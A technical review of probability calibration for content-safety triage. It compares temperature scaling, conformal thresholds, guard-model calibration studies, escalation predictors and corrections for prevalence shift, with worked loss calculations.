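One earlier solution, cutoff calibration error, considers only remappings that preserve the order of the scores. This makes it easy to estimate, but it can miss miscalibration that only a reordering would fix. Soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), from Bairaktari and colleagues, allows all remappings but assumes that the user rounds each score to a grid and acts on the rounded value. Each score is rounded up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average unchanged. Many items then share each grid point, so a sample can be used to check whether the scores there are right. A fine grid makes the estimate noisy and a coarse one loses detail, so SCDL uses the grid spacing that is about equal to the loss measured with it.

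Bairaktari and colleagues prove that the error in estimating SCDL from n items shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The error for binned and smooth ECE, which also limit the loss of every decision-maker, shrinks more slowly, as 1/∛n. At 10,000 items, these rates are 0.01 and about 0.05, but the rate for SCDL also includes a logarithmic factor of about 9, so theory alone does not show an advantage for SCDL at this sample size. In their experiments, however, SCDL varied least from sample to sample in most settings.

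The guarantee that SCDL provides is too weak for triage at low prevalence. Swap regret is at most four times SCDL when payoffs are between 0 and 1. An SCDL of 0.01 would therefore limit swap regret to 0.04, or 0.8 units per item if the worst mistake loses 20 units. Allowing every item at 1% prevalence loses only 0.2 units per item on average. SCDL is better suited to comparing classifiers than to guaranteeing a limit on a triage system's losses.

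### Rescaling and abstention

Many engineers expect calibration to help with abstention, the part of triage in which a classifier leaves the items it is least confident about to people. Researchers judge abstention by coverage, the share of items decided automatically, and by selective risk, the error rate among those items. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real classifiers with one that ranks its predictions perfectly, giving every correct prediction higher confidence than every wrong one. With a perfect ranking, a classifier with 90% accuracy could decide 90% of items without any errors. At 95% coverage, its accuracy on the items it decides would be 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%.

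They attribute the gap between this ideal and a real classifier to labels that the input does not determine, a model too weak for the task, confidence scores that rank items in the wrong order, sampling noise, and problems such as incomplete training or changed data. Of these, rescaling confidence could reduce only the ranking error, but a correction that preserves the order accepts the same items at any given coverage, so it leaves selective risk unchanged.

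Rabanser and Papernot tested this with three image networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling lowered ECE for all three but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging can rerank items. They advise against histogram binning for abstention, since it makes the choice among tied items random.

These results are consistent with the worked example in which T = 2 saved 800 units. The thresholds in that example stayed fixed at 0.05 and 0.90, so scaling sent every item to review and cut coverage from 100% to zero. Rabanser and Papernot compare classifiers at equal coverage, where that saving cannot occur.

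Their theory also treats all errors as equally bad, and they acknowledge that errors of unequal severity would need a different version. This limitation matters for triage because no single threshold on confidence can reproduce the triage rule. An item with a harm probability of 0.06 has confidence 0.94 and goes to review, while one with a harm probability of 0.91 has confidence 0.91 and is blocked, even though the first item has the higher confidence.

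To check whether the ranking can be improved, an operator can train a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the input contains information that the ranking doesn't use. Rescaling the confidence will not recover that information, but a model that uses the input features might.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) found that temperature scaling did not improve the choice of which pixels to defer to a person when a network labelled retinal photographs. The network marked each pixel of 20 photographs as blood vessel or background and deferred the most uncertain ones. One version measured uncertainty by how much the prediction varied between flipped and rotated copies of the image. Another compared 30 runs with random parts of the network switched off. Scaling did not change how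 well either version separated wrongly labelled pixels from correctly labelled ones.

This is weak evidence against calibration, because scaling did not improve calibration. ECE did not fall in either of the paper's two sets of figures. It was below 0.04 before scaling, so there was little to correct. The pixel ranking also came from the variation between predictions, which an order-preserving correction could not have changed.

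The rule for choosing which pixels to defer had a much larger effect. With the 30-run version, a single threshold for all images deferred 33.4% of pixels and cut the error rate on the rest by 26.5%. Deferring the most uncertain 25% of pixels in each image cut it by 42.4%. Maganti concludes that researchers should judge uncertainty estimates by the decisions they lead to. The comparison of rules supports this conclusion better than the scaling test does.

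### Does calibration make errors harder to detect?

Researchers disagree about whether calibration helps a system detect its own errors. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for this purpose. They measured AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Label smoothing, which trains a network on softened labels, lowered AUROC by 6 to 9 percentage points on each of four networks trained on CIFAR-10. For a 110-layer ResNet, label smoothing lowered AUROC from 90.8% to 81.9%, while training on blends of two images instead lowered it to 86.9%.

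Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods often match average confidence to accuracy by lowering confidence overall. This also lowers the confidence of correct predictions, bringing it closer to that of incorrect ones. The researchers separated the two better by training for flat minima, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a study of 523 ImageNet classifiers by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, reached a more favourable conclusion about temperature scaling, finding that it improved AUROC and abstention "for the most part". An earlier version, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), made the stronger claim that scaling improved both consistently and greatly.

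Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different methods. The large losses described above came from training methods, which change the network itself. Zhu and colleagues count temperature scaling among the methods that hinder error detection more than they help, but in their list of findings they claim only that it cannot improve error detection. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), repeats the claim of harm for both training methods and corrections made after training. The ImageNet results conflict with both the claim that temperature scaling hinders error detection and the weaker claim that it cannot improve it, although the number of classes may explain part of the difference. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which gives scaling more opportunities to change the order of items than the 10 classes of CIFAR-10.

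In binary triage, temperature scaling does not change the ranking of cases. Training methods meant to improve calibration can change it, so an operator should check the ranking before adopting one.

### How scaling reorders items with several classes

With three or more classes, two items can swap places when the temperature changes. Consider one item with logits of 2, 1.9 and −10, and another with logits of 1, 0.2 and 0.2:

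| | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Item with logits 2, 1.9, −10 | 0.525 | 0.512 |
| Item with logits 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.527 | 0.427 |

The second item ranks first at T = 1, and the first item ranks first at T = 2. The reason is visible in the formula for confidence,

confidence = 1 / (1 + sum over the other classes of e^(−d/T)),

where d is the distance from the top logit to the other class's logit. The first item has one very close rival, whose term is already near its maximum of 1, and one rival so distant that it hardly counts at either temperature. The second item has two rivals at a moderate distance, and both gain substantially as T rises. With only two classes, the sum has a single term, so the item with the larger distance always has the higher confidence.

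Two items change order whenever the temperature at which their confidences are equal lies between 1 and the fitted temperature. These two have equal confidence at a temperature of about 1.01 and keep their new order at every higher one. Rabanser and Papernot consider such swaps too rare to matter much, because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures, but a swap doesn't require them to be equal at the fitted temperature itself. Swaps could therefore be common enough to explain the ImageNet gains. How many occur, and whether they help, depends on the network and the data.

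### Setting thresholds with an error guarantee

An operator who can state a tolerable error rate can set thresholds without knowing any costs or probabilities. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2024, also provides a guarantee for future items. Let L_i(t) be the loss on labelled item i when the threshold is t. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must never fall as t rises. The operator chooses the largest t for which

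( L_1(t) + … + L_n(t) + 1 ) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the tolerable average loss. The expected loss on the next item is then at most α.

The extra 1 in the numerator is the maximum loss, assigned to the next item because its label is still unknown. The guarantee holds because the next item is equally likely to take any place among the n + 1 items. If its true loss were known, the operator could choose a threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 items within α. Using the maximum loss instead can only make the threshold stricter.

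To allow no more than 5% of harmful items through, the operator needs labelled harmful items. With 199 of them, the operator sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, so the system would allow the nine that score below it. A new harmful item is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order, and the system allows it only if it takes one of the lowest ten, so the probability of a miss is 10/200, or 5%. The method uses only the order of the scores, so raw and temperature-scaled scores lead to the same decisions.

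Applying the method at both ends of the scale gives a form of conformal triage. The harmful items are used to set a lower threshold that limits the share of harmful items allowed, and the benign items are used to set an upper threshold that limits the share of benign items blocked. Items between the thresholds go to review. If the classifier is so good that the thresholds cross, items between them qualify for both automatic actions, and the operator can send those to review too.

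The guarantee holds only if the labelled items and the future ones are interchangeable, which they won't be if the traffic changes or people learn to evade the classifier. It is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 199 harmful items, the real miss rate for a particular set would usually be between about 2% and 8%. The guarantee doesn't cover each group separately, so the miss rate could be much higher in a rare language.

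The method needs many labels when harm is rare. Even with no misses, the formula gives 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of labelled harmful items, so a 1% limit on misses requires at least 99 of them. If 1% of items are harmful, finding that many means labelling about 9,900 randomly chosen items.

A limit on the share of benign items blocked can also permit many wrong blocks. Among 10,000 items at 1% prevalence, 100 are harmful, and a 1% limit would allow 99 wrong blocks, for a total loss of 990 units. Limiting the share of blocks that are wrong would be more useful, but this simple version of the method does not apply because that share can rise or fall as the threshold moves.

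Choosing a threshold with a conformal method does not reorder the items, although Rabanser and Papernot list conformal methods among the remedies for poor ordering. With a poor classifier, the system meets the error limits by sending more items to review. If the classifier gives every item a score of 0.01, the system can meet both limits only by reviewing all 10,000 items. The resulting loss is 10,000 units, five times the loss from allowing everything.

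## What have tests on content-safety and clinical classifiers found?

General-purpose language models tend to be badly overconfident when they moderate content. *Safety-Flag* compares six of them, all released in 2023 or 2024 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on about 1,400 items from seven public safety benchmarks. Half of the items are harmful, and they range from ordinary prompts and conversations to jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules). Each model either flagged an item or did not, and its harm probability was calculated from the logits of the two answer tokens.

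Each temperature in the table comes from a random half of the items, and each expected calibration error (ECE) from the other half, averaged over 20 random splits:

| Model | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86% | 19% | 9% | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 27% | 8% | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 15% | 26% | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
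| Mistral-7B | 75% | 40% | 10% | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 68% | 10% | 54% | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 85% | 8% | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 on 700 items, so little measurable calibration error remains after scaling for any model except Llama. Llama flags 89% of the items, although only half are harmful. Scaling cannot correct that bias because it leaves the harm probability of every flagged item above 0.5.

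Scaling also left every decision as it was. Llama still flags 85% of benign items, and OLMo still misses 54% of harmful ones. Yet OLMo has the lowest uncorrected ECE of the five models that *Safety-Flag* ranks. (Qwen2.5-32B is outside the ranking because some of its runs used reduced numerical precision.)

### Errors by class, and after review

*Safety-Flag* also gives ECE separately for harmful and benign items, and the error rate that remains when people review the half of the items on which a model is least confident:

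| Model | ECE on harmful items | ECE on benign items | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.080 | 0.172 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.073 | 0.264 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.250 | 0.139 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.085 | 0.322 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.310 | 0.063 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.030 | 0.730 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

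The ECE figures for each class mostly reflect the error rates. Llama's average confidence on benign items is about 0.88, but it gets only 15% of them right, and the difference is its ECE of 0.73. Its ECE on harmful items is only 0.03 because it flags nearly everything with high confidence, which happens to be right for those items, so the low figure doesn't show that its scores there are trustworthy.

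Review helped every model, but some much more than others. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell by two thirds, while OLMo was still wrong on a quarter of the items it decided alone. Temperature scaling would not change these results, since it keeps the items in the same order.

The six models also stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For every model, this stated confidence had a lower ECE than the token probabilities (0.040 versus 0.127 for OLMo on the full set of items, for example) but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. An operator who chose between the two signals by ECE would therefore send reviewers a less useful selection of items.

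### Does one temperature give usable thresholds?

*Safety-Flag* concludes that a deployment can "obtain calibrated thresholds by fitting one temperature on a held-out validation set". For a weak model, these thresholds are calibrated only in a sense that doesn't help with triage.

Llama has a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 1.422 and is wrong on 46.4% of items. Each wrong answer adds at least the magnitude of its logit to the NLL total, so the wrong answers' logits average at most 1.422/0.464, or about 3.1, in magnitude. Dividing by the temperature of 9.0 lowers that limit to 0.34, which corresponds to a harm probability of 0.58 or 0.42, depending on the logit's sign. A raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.62.

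With the triage thresholds of 0.05 and 0.90, the scaled system would block an item only if its raw logit were above 19.8, and allow it only if the logit were below −26.5. It would therefore probably send almost everything to review. That is reasonable for a model that is right 54% of the time, but the low ECE comes mostly from moving scores towards 0.5.

The claim is more plausible for Qwen2.5-32B, whose logits are much larger and whose scores stay spread out after scaling. But its scaled scores are accurate only for traffic that is half harmful. In the benchmark, 83% of the items it flags are harmful. At 1% prevalence and the same error rates, only 4.7% would be. Under the triage losses, the average flagged item would then not be worth reviewing, even though its scaled score is above 0.5. An operator would also need to correct the scores for prevalence before using fixed thresholds.

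Swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in the instructions reduced the share of harmful items that OLMo missed in a benchmark of moral judgements from 80% to 2%, but raised its false-alarm rate from 3% to 73%. A temperature fitted with one assignment of letters therefore can't be trusted with the other. Some commercial models, including gpt-5.4-mini, one of three extra models in the comparison, have interfaces that hide token probabilities, so only the confidence that the model states can be scaled.

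### Dedicated guard models on the same items

*Safety-Flag* ran four guard models on six of the seven benchmarks, leaving out the one on moral judgements because guards are not designed for it. The last column below is the loss in the triage example if the operator reviews every flagged item and allows the rest, for 10,000 items at 1% prevalence:

| Classifier | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE | Loss in units |
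|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the six general models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 3,703 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 1,231 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 1,604 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 1,430 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 2,269 |

All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general model and were better calibrated. Part of the advantage of WildGuard and Aegis may come from training data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names. On benchmarks without known overlap, the guards' average ECE was 0.13.

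The guards' order by loss is almost the reverse of their order by ECE. Aegis has the lowest ECE, but using it this way would lose more than the 2,000 units lost by allowing everything. Its false-alarm rate of 18.7% means about 1,850 wasted reviews when only 1 item in 100 is harmful. Llama Guard 3 has the lowest loss, even though it misses a third of the harmful items.

These losses are only a rough guide to losses on real traffic. Some benign benchmark items are meant to resemble harmful ones, so false-alarm rates on ordinary posts are probably lower. The table also uses each guard's default cut-off, and an operator could choose a better one.

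### A temperature fitted on one dataset and used on others

An earlier study, published by Liu and colleagues in 2024, found much smaller gains from temperature scaling. They tested nine guard models on twelve datasets. They fitted each model's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the safe ones are worded similarly to the unsafe ones, and then applied that temperature to the other datasets.

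Temperature scaling usually lowered average ECE by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points for guard models that judged a language model's responses. For MD-Judge, which was the best calibrated before scaling, ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Liu and colleagues note that MD-Judge was not overconfident in their reliability diagrams, so a temperature above 1 would have made it underconfident.

Temperature scaling lowered average ECE by at most 2.2 percentage points for guard models that classified users' prompts. This overstates the benefit because the published averages include XSTest, the dataset used to fit the temperature. On the other six prompt datasets, scaling lowered average ECE by less than one point for three guard models and raised it for the other three. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but its average across the other six datasets fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%.

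Fitting the temperature on similar data worked better. Liu and colleagues took 100 items from the training part of the WildGuardMix dataset, fitted new temperatures for three guards and measured ECE on the test part:

| Guard and task | Uncorrected | T from XSTest | T from WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
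| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard, responses | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2, responses | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

### Why the two studies differ

The choice of fitting data explains part of the gap between the studies. *Safety-Flag* draws its fitting and test items from the same pool, so both sets contain the same mixture of content. But fitting the temperature on matching data cut the guards' ECE by only a fifth to a third, far less than the reductions in *Safety-Flag*, so other factors must also contribute to the gap.

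One explanation is that the general models' logits were much more inflated to begin with. Five of the six temperatures fitted to these models are above 5, the highest value Liu and colleagues allowed in their search. Several of the guards were not overconfident in the reliability diagrams, so dividing their logits by a number above 1 could do little good.

The two studies also measure ECE differently. Liu and colleagues calculate it for each dataset and average the results, whereas the scaled figures in *Safety-Flag* pool all seven benchmarks. Pooling lets errors in different directions cancel. OLMo's uncorrected ECE is 0.127 on the pooled items, but it averages 0.172 across the separate benchmarks and is 0.446 on BeaverTails, a set of prompts with responses. OLMo is right on about 50% of the BeaverTails items and 88% of those from XSTest. A single temperature assigns the same confidence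 to the same logit on both, so the model can be well calibrated on the pooled items while still being miscalibrated on each benchmark.

The share of harmful items also varies greatly between the datasets Liu and colleagues used. About 13% of the prompts in ToxicChat are harmful, compared with 100% in two other datasets. When every item is harmful, accuracy is the share of items the guard catches. A guard that tends to answer "safe" therefore looks much worse calibrated on those two datasets than on ToxicChat, and no single temperature can suit both.

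### WildGuard and the limits of the overconfidence explanation

On prompts from jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues cite this result to warn that a model can classify well and still give unreliable probabilities. They also describe guard models in general as overconfident.

Overconfidence cannot account for most of WildGuard's 34.9% ECE on these prompts. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the predictions are wrong. Since confidence never exceeds 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident bin can't be larger than the bin's error rate, so overconfident bins can contribute at most about 13 points to ECE. If the F1 and ECE describe the same predictions, the other 21 or more points must come from correct predictions with too little confidence, and a temperature above 1 would lower that confidence further.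 In the experiment, temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 34.3%.

Llama Guard's results on 239 harmful prompts are similarly puzzling, because it missed 49.8% of them but had an ECE of 68.1%. Liu and colleagues do not explain either pair of figures, so the direction of the errors is less certain than their general finding that the guards were poorly calibrated.

Calibration also depended on which language model had written the response. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for responses from Qwen and 37.3% for those from Koala. Each subset contains only about 60 responses, so chance could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

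### Correcting a bias without labels

Liu and colleagues also tested contextual calibration, which needs no labelled items. The engineer gives the guard a blank prompt, records its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe", and divides all later probabilities by them. With two classes this subtracts a constant from every logit:

corrected logit = logit for the item − logit for the blank prompt.

Contextual calibration only shifts the scores, whereas temperature scaling only changes their spread. On prompts, contextual calibration gave a lower average ECE than temperature scaling for four of the six guards, which suggests that part of the error in those four was a bias towards one answer.

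The blank prompt can also give a very poor estimate of the bias. WildGuard assigned it a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction adds about 5.3 to the log-odds of harm for every prompt, which raises a harm probability of 0.01 to 0.67. WildGuard's ECE fell almost to zero on the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI Moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe. In response classification, contextual calibration raised MD-Judge's average ECE from 11.4% to 33.3%.

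### Newer guard models

Newer work tries to build better calibration into the guard itself. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained LLaDA-Guard, which does not predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". It is a masked diffusion model, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. It hides parts of the text under review and measures how well it can restore them, first under the assumption that the text is unsafe and then under the assumption that it is safe. Its logit is

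log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe).

Lek and colleagues argue that a guard trained to output one verdict word can rely on a few alarming phrases, while their LLaDA-Guard has to account for the whole text. In their own tests, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of the guards compared, at 8.75%, while Qwen3Guard had 13.84%. Turning LLaDA-Guard's logit directly into a probability assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so the scores would be too high on most platforms without a further correction.

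Their comparison shows that miscalibration can lead a guard that ranks items well to make poor decisions. On the ToxicChat dataset, Qwen3Guard 8B ranked prompts better than LLaDA-Guard, scoring 89.8% against 84.5% on a measure that averages precision over all thresholds. But at the usual cut-off of 0.5, its F1 was only 68.9%, compared with 77.6% for LLaDA-Guard. ShieldGemma 2B had a wider gap on the SafeRLHF dataset, with a ranking score of 90.9% and an F1 of 26.2%. If all its flags were correct, that F1 would mean it caught only about 15% of the harmful responses. Most of them must have scored below 0.5. Temperature scaling would leave those scores below the cut-off, whereas adding a constant could move them above it.

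Many guards now also judge the actions of AI agents, which use tools and work through long tasks. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on logs of such tasks and on cases where the input includes the rules. Every public guard they tested had an ECE above 30 points on at least one of these unfamiliar formats. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, responses, conversations and agent logs, then trained a small guard to treat all versions of a case alike. The training loss penalized overconfidence more than underconfidence because, they reasoned, reviewers can deal with hesitant verdicts.

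On three unfamiliar benchmarks, this training lowered the guard's ECE by 35 points on average and raised its F1 by 45. Much of the improvement in calibration may simply come from the improvement in accuracy, because a guard that is confidently wrong about half the items has a high ECE. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) also reports a calibration benefit from consistency, here from training guards to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text.

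### Learning when to escalate

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict a language model's content-moderation mistakes and tested it with nine language models. Most of the team works at the company Zefr.

The moderator outputs "yes", "no", "not enough evidence" or "the policy does not cover this", along with a confidence level. A simple linear model then estimates the probability that the answer is correct from the token probabilities, the stated confidence and whether the answer was inconclusive. If the estimate is below a threshold, the item goes to a person. The reason for an inconclusive answer also helps with routing, since missing evidence calls for an experienced reviewer and a policy gap calls for a new rule.

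The clearest gains were on English texts from the OpenAI Moderation dataset. With gpt-4o-mini as the moderator, the second model ranked a correct decision above a wrong one 93.5% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the moderator's best single signal. Escalations fell from 331 to 148 out of 900 decisions.

Bachar and colleagues report that this cut costs by 71%, from $132 to $38, compared with a rule that uses the gap between the two most likely answers. Their cost formula is

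C = c_mis × missed errors + (c_rev − c_mis) × caught errors + c_rev × correct decisions escalated,

where c_mis is the loss from an error and c_rev the price of a review, set at about 0.64 of c_mis. This formula counts each caught error's benefit twice, because the error leaves the first term and also earns a credit in the second.

A plain sum of losses gives a more modest result. The published scores imply that the second model caught 105 of the moderator's 150 errors and escalated 43 correct decisions, while the simpler rule caught 117 errors and escalated 214 correct decisions. With the loss from one error as the unit, the totals are as follows:

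| Policy | Missed errors | Reviews | Loss if a review costs 0.64 | Loss if a review costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the moderator | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Gap between the top two answers | 33 | 331 | 245 | 50 |
| Second model | 45 | 148 | 140 | 52 |

The second model is still much better than the simpler rule at the study's own prices, but it saves only 7% compared with never asking a person. With a plain sum, escalation is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 64%, but with the formula it is worthwhile from 32%. A threshold tuned on the plain sum might therefore save more.

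If a review counts a twentieth as much as an error, as it does for missed harmful items in the triage example, the simpler rule does slightly better because it catches more errors. Both rules would need new thresholds at that weighting, so it is unclear which would then do better. Still, a benefit measured at one weighting may not carry over to another.

On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, the second model again reduced both costs and escalations for gpt-4o-mini, but it brought no saving over the simpler rule for three open models. Each test set of about 300 decisions contained only 45 errors, so small differences between methods mean little. Bachar and colleagues also asked the moderators to reason before answering, but this made them more confident and worse calibrated, and the main results exclude it.

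### Calibration intercept and slope

Medical researchers often describe calibration with two numbers instead of ECE. They take patients whose outcomes are known and fit the line

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the stated risk.

Here a is the calibration intercept and b is the calibration slope. A calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. If the slope is 1, a negative intercept means the risks are too high, and a positive intercept means they are too low. Unlike ECE, these two numbers show the direction of the error and indicate a possible correction.

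Temperature scaling adjusts only the slope, which is 1/T for a fitted temperature of T. The temperatures in *Safety-Flag* range from 2.7 to 9.0, so the slopes range from 0.37 down to 0.11. Contextual calibration adjusts only the intercept, and Platt scaling fits both.

Suppose a hospital tests a risk model on its own patients and finds an intercept of −1 and a slope of 0.5:

| Stated risk | Real risk | Risk after scaling with T = 2 | Temperature that would correct this score |
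|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 13% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 11% | 25% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 19% | 40% | 0.6 |
| 90% | 52% | 75% | 22 |

T = 2 matches the slope exactly, but every corrected risk is still far too high because temperature scaling cannot correct the intercept. No single temperature would work, because each score needs a different one. If the hospital orders further tests for patients with a risk above 10%, using T = 2 would lead it to test patients whose real risk is 5%. Platt scaling would correct all four scores.

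Studies do not all define the intercept the same way, so a reader needs to know which definition each study uses before comparing their intercepts. Many fix the slope at 1 before estimating the intercept, which then shows only whether the predicted risks are too high or too low on average. In the example above, that intercept would depend on how many patients fall in each row.

The intercept and slope are also uncertain when few patients have the outcome. For a rare outcome, the standard error of the intercept with a fixed slope is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of cases. With 20 cases it is 0.22, so the real odds could be about 1.6 times higher or lower than estimated. Because the method fits a straight line, a model can also have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 even if its predictions are too high in one range and too low in another.

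### Effects on medical decisions

The decision tree in the donor-kidney comparison described earlier had an extreme slope of 0.13, making it about as overconfident as the general language models in *Safety-Flag*. With that slope and an intercept of 0, a stated risk of 99% would mean a real risk of only about 65%.

The kidney study measured probabilities, not how doctors used them. The brain-injury experiment, in which a miscalibrated model was worse than no model for some patients, is more relevant to decisions. But both studies analysed existing patient records, so neither shows how a doctor would respond to a badly calibrated score.

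*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a score could mislead a doctor. The guide covers models that read pulse signals from devices such as smartwatches, for example to estimate blood pressure or detect an irregular heartbeat. In its example, a doctor gives a drug if a measured quantity is above a limit. If the model provides only one estimate, just above the limit, the doctor knows little more than that treatment is more likely to be right than wrong.

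If the model also gives a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, the doctor can treat when the whole range is above the limit, withhold treatment when it is all below, and measure again when the range includes the limit. Automated triage works the same way, with a review in place of another measurement.

A range that is too narrow is dangerous. Suppose the range lies just above the limit, and a true value outside the range is equally likely to be above or below it. If the range contains the true value 95% of the time, the chance of treating a patient who is below the limit is at most 2.5%. If it contains the true value only 80% of the time, that chance can be as high as 10%. In both cases, the doctor would treat without taking the second measurement that could have prevented the mistake.

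Correcting such a model requires reliable labels, which can be hard to get. Harris and colleagues note that datasets for detecting atrial fibrillation, a common heart-rhythm disorder, from pulse signals are either small or rely on automated labels that may be wrong. Fitting a temperature or calibration slope to those automated labels would calibrate the model to the labelling software's output, including its errors.

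## Does a fitted temperature still hold after deployment?

A fitted temperature gives correct probabilities after deployment only if new items with a given logit are harmful as often as calibration items with that logit were. Testing on more items from the same source can't show whether this will be true. In *Safety-Flag*, for example, the temperature of 5.9 for Qwen2.5-32B had a standard deviation of only 0.3 across random splits, but every split came from the same benchmarks.

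After launch, harmful items can become rarer or more common, the content can change, and people can adjust what they submit in response to the classifier's decisions. The operator may not notice these changes because a triage system normally collects labels only for the items it sends to review.

### Changes in prevalence

Bayes' rule splits an item's odds of harm into two factors:

odds of harm = π/(1 − π) × L,

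where π is the prevalence and L is how many times more often such an item appears among harmful items than among benign ones. If the prevalence changes from π₀ to π₁ and L stays the same, then

new odds = old odds × [ π₁/(1 − π₁) ] / [ π₀/(1 − π₀) ].

Suppose an engineer calibrates a guard model on a benchmark in which half the items are harmful, and the platform's prevalence is 1%. The prevalence odds fall from 1 to 1/99, so every item's odds of harm are 99 times lower than its score implies:

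| Calibrated score at 50% prevalence | Odds | Odds at 1% prevalence | Correct score at 1% prevalence | Temperature that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | None |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.091 | 0.083 | None |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 0.50 | None (infinite) |
| 0.999 | 999 | 10.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 |

The correction subtracts ln 99, or about 4.6, from every logit, which is the same as changing the intercept in Platt scaling. No temperature can do this, because the score of 0.90 has to fall below 0.5, and dividing a logit by a positive temperature can't change its sign.

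The operator can also leave the scores alone and convert the thresholds. On the benchmark's scale, the 0.05 threshold becomes 0.84 and the 0.90 threshold becomes 0.9989. Without either change, the system would review every item with a score between 0.05 and 0.84, even though allowing them would lead to a smaller loss.

The temperature still matters. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that the best correction is the ordinary recalibration followed by an adjustment for prevalence. An error left over from recalibration stays the same size in log-odds, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* notes, but it can grow in probability. Suppose items scored 0.99 on the balanced benchmark are harmful 95% of the time, an error of 4 percentage points. At 1% prevalence, the adjusted score is 0.50 and the real rate is 0.16, an error of 34 points.

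Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested such a correction on 30 medical image tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They added an intercept for each class to the temperature, and weighted each calibration item by its class's expected share after deployment divided by that class's share in the calibration set. With temperature scaling alone, calibration error grew as the class shares in deployment moved further from those in the calibration set, while the weighted correction kept it close to zero. Across the 24 two-class tasks, decisions based on the corrected scores had an expected cost about 25% lower than decisions without recalibration. Cut-offs tuned on the original data did not transfer to the new class shares.

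Godau and colleagues created these shifts by removing items from the test sets. Their most extreme ratio was 10 to 1, or about 9% prevalence with two classes, so the experiments don't test the larger correction needed at 1%. Removing items at random also guarantees the formula's assumption, known as label shift, that harmful and benign items each look the same as before and only their shares have changed. This is plausible if a disease becomes more common but looks the same on a scan, but much less plausible if a new kind of scam has made harmful posts more common.

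*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) points out that a pure change in prevalence leaves the area under the ROC curve unchanged, so comparing the area on old and new labelled items is one check on this assumption. If the two areas differ by more than chance would explain, something other than prevalence has changed. An unchanged area doesn't prove that only prevalence has changed.

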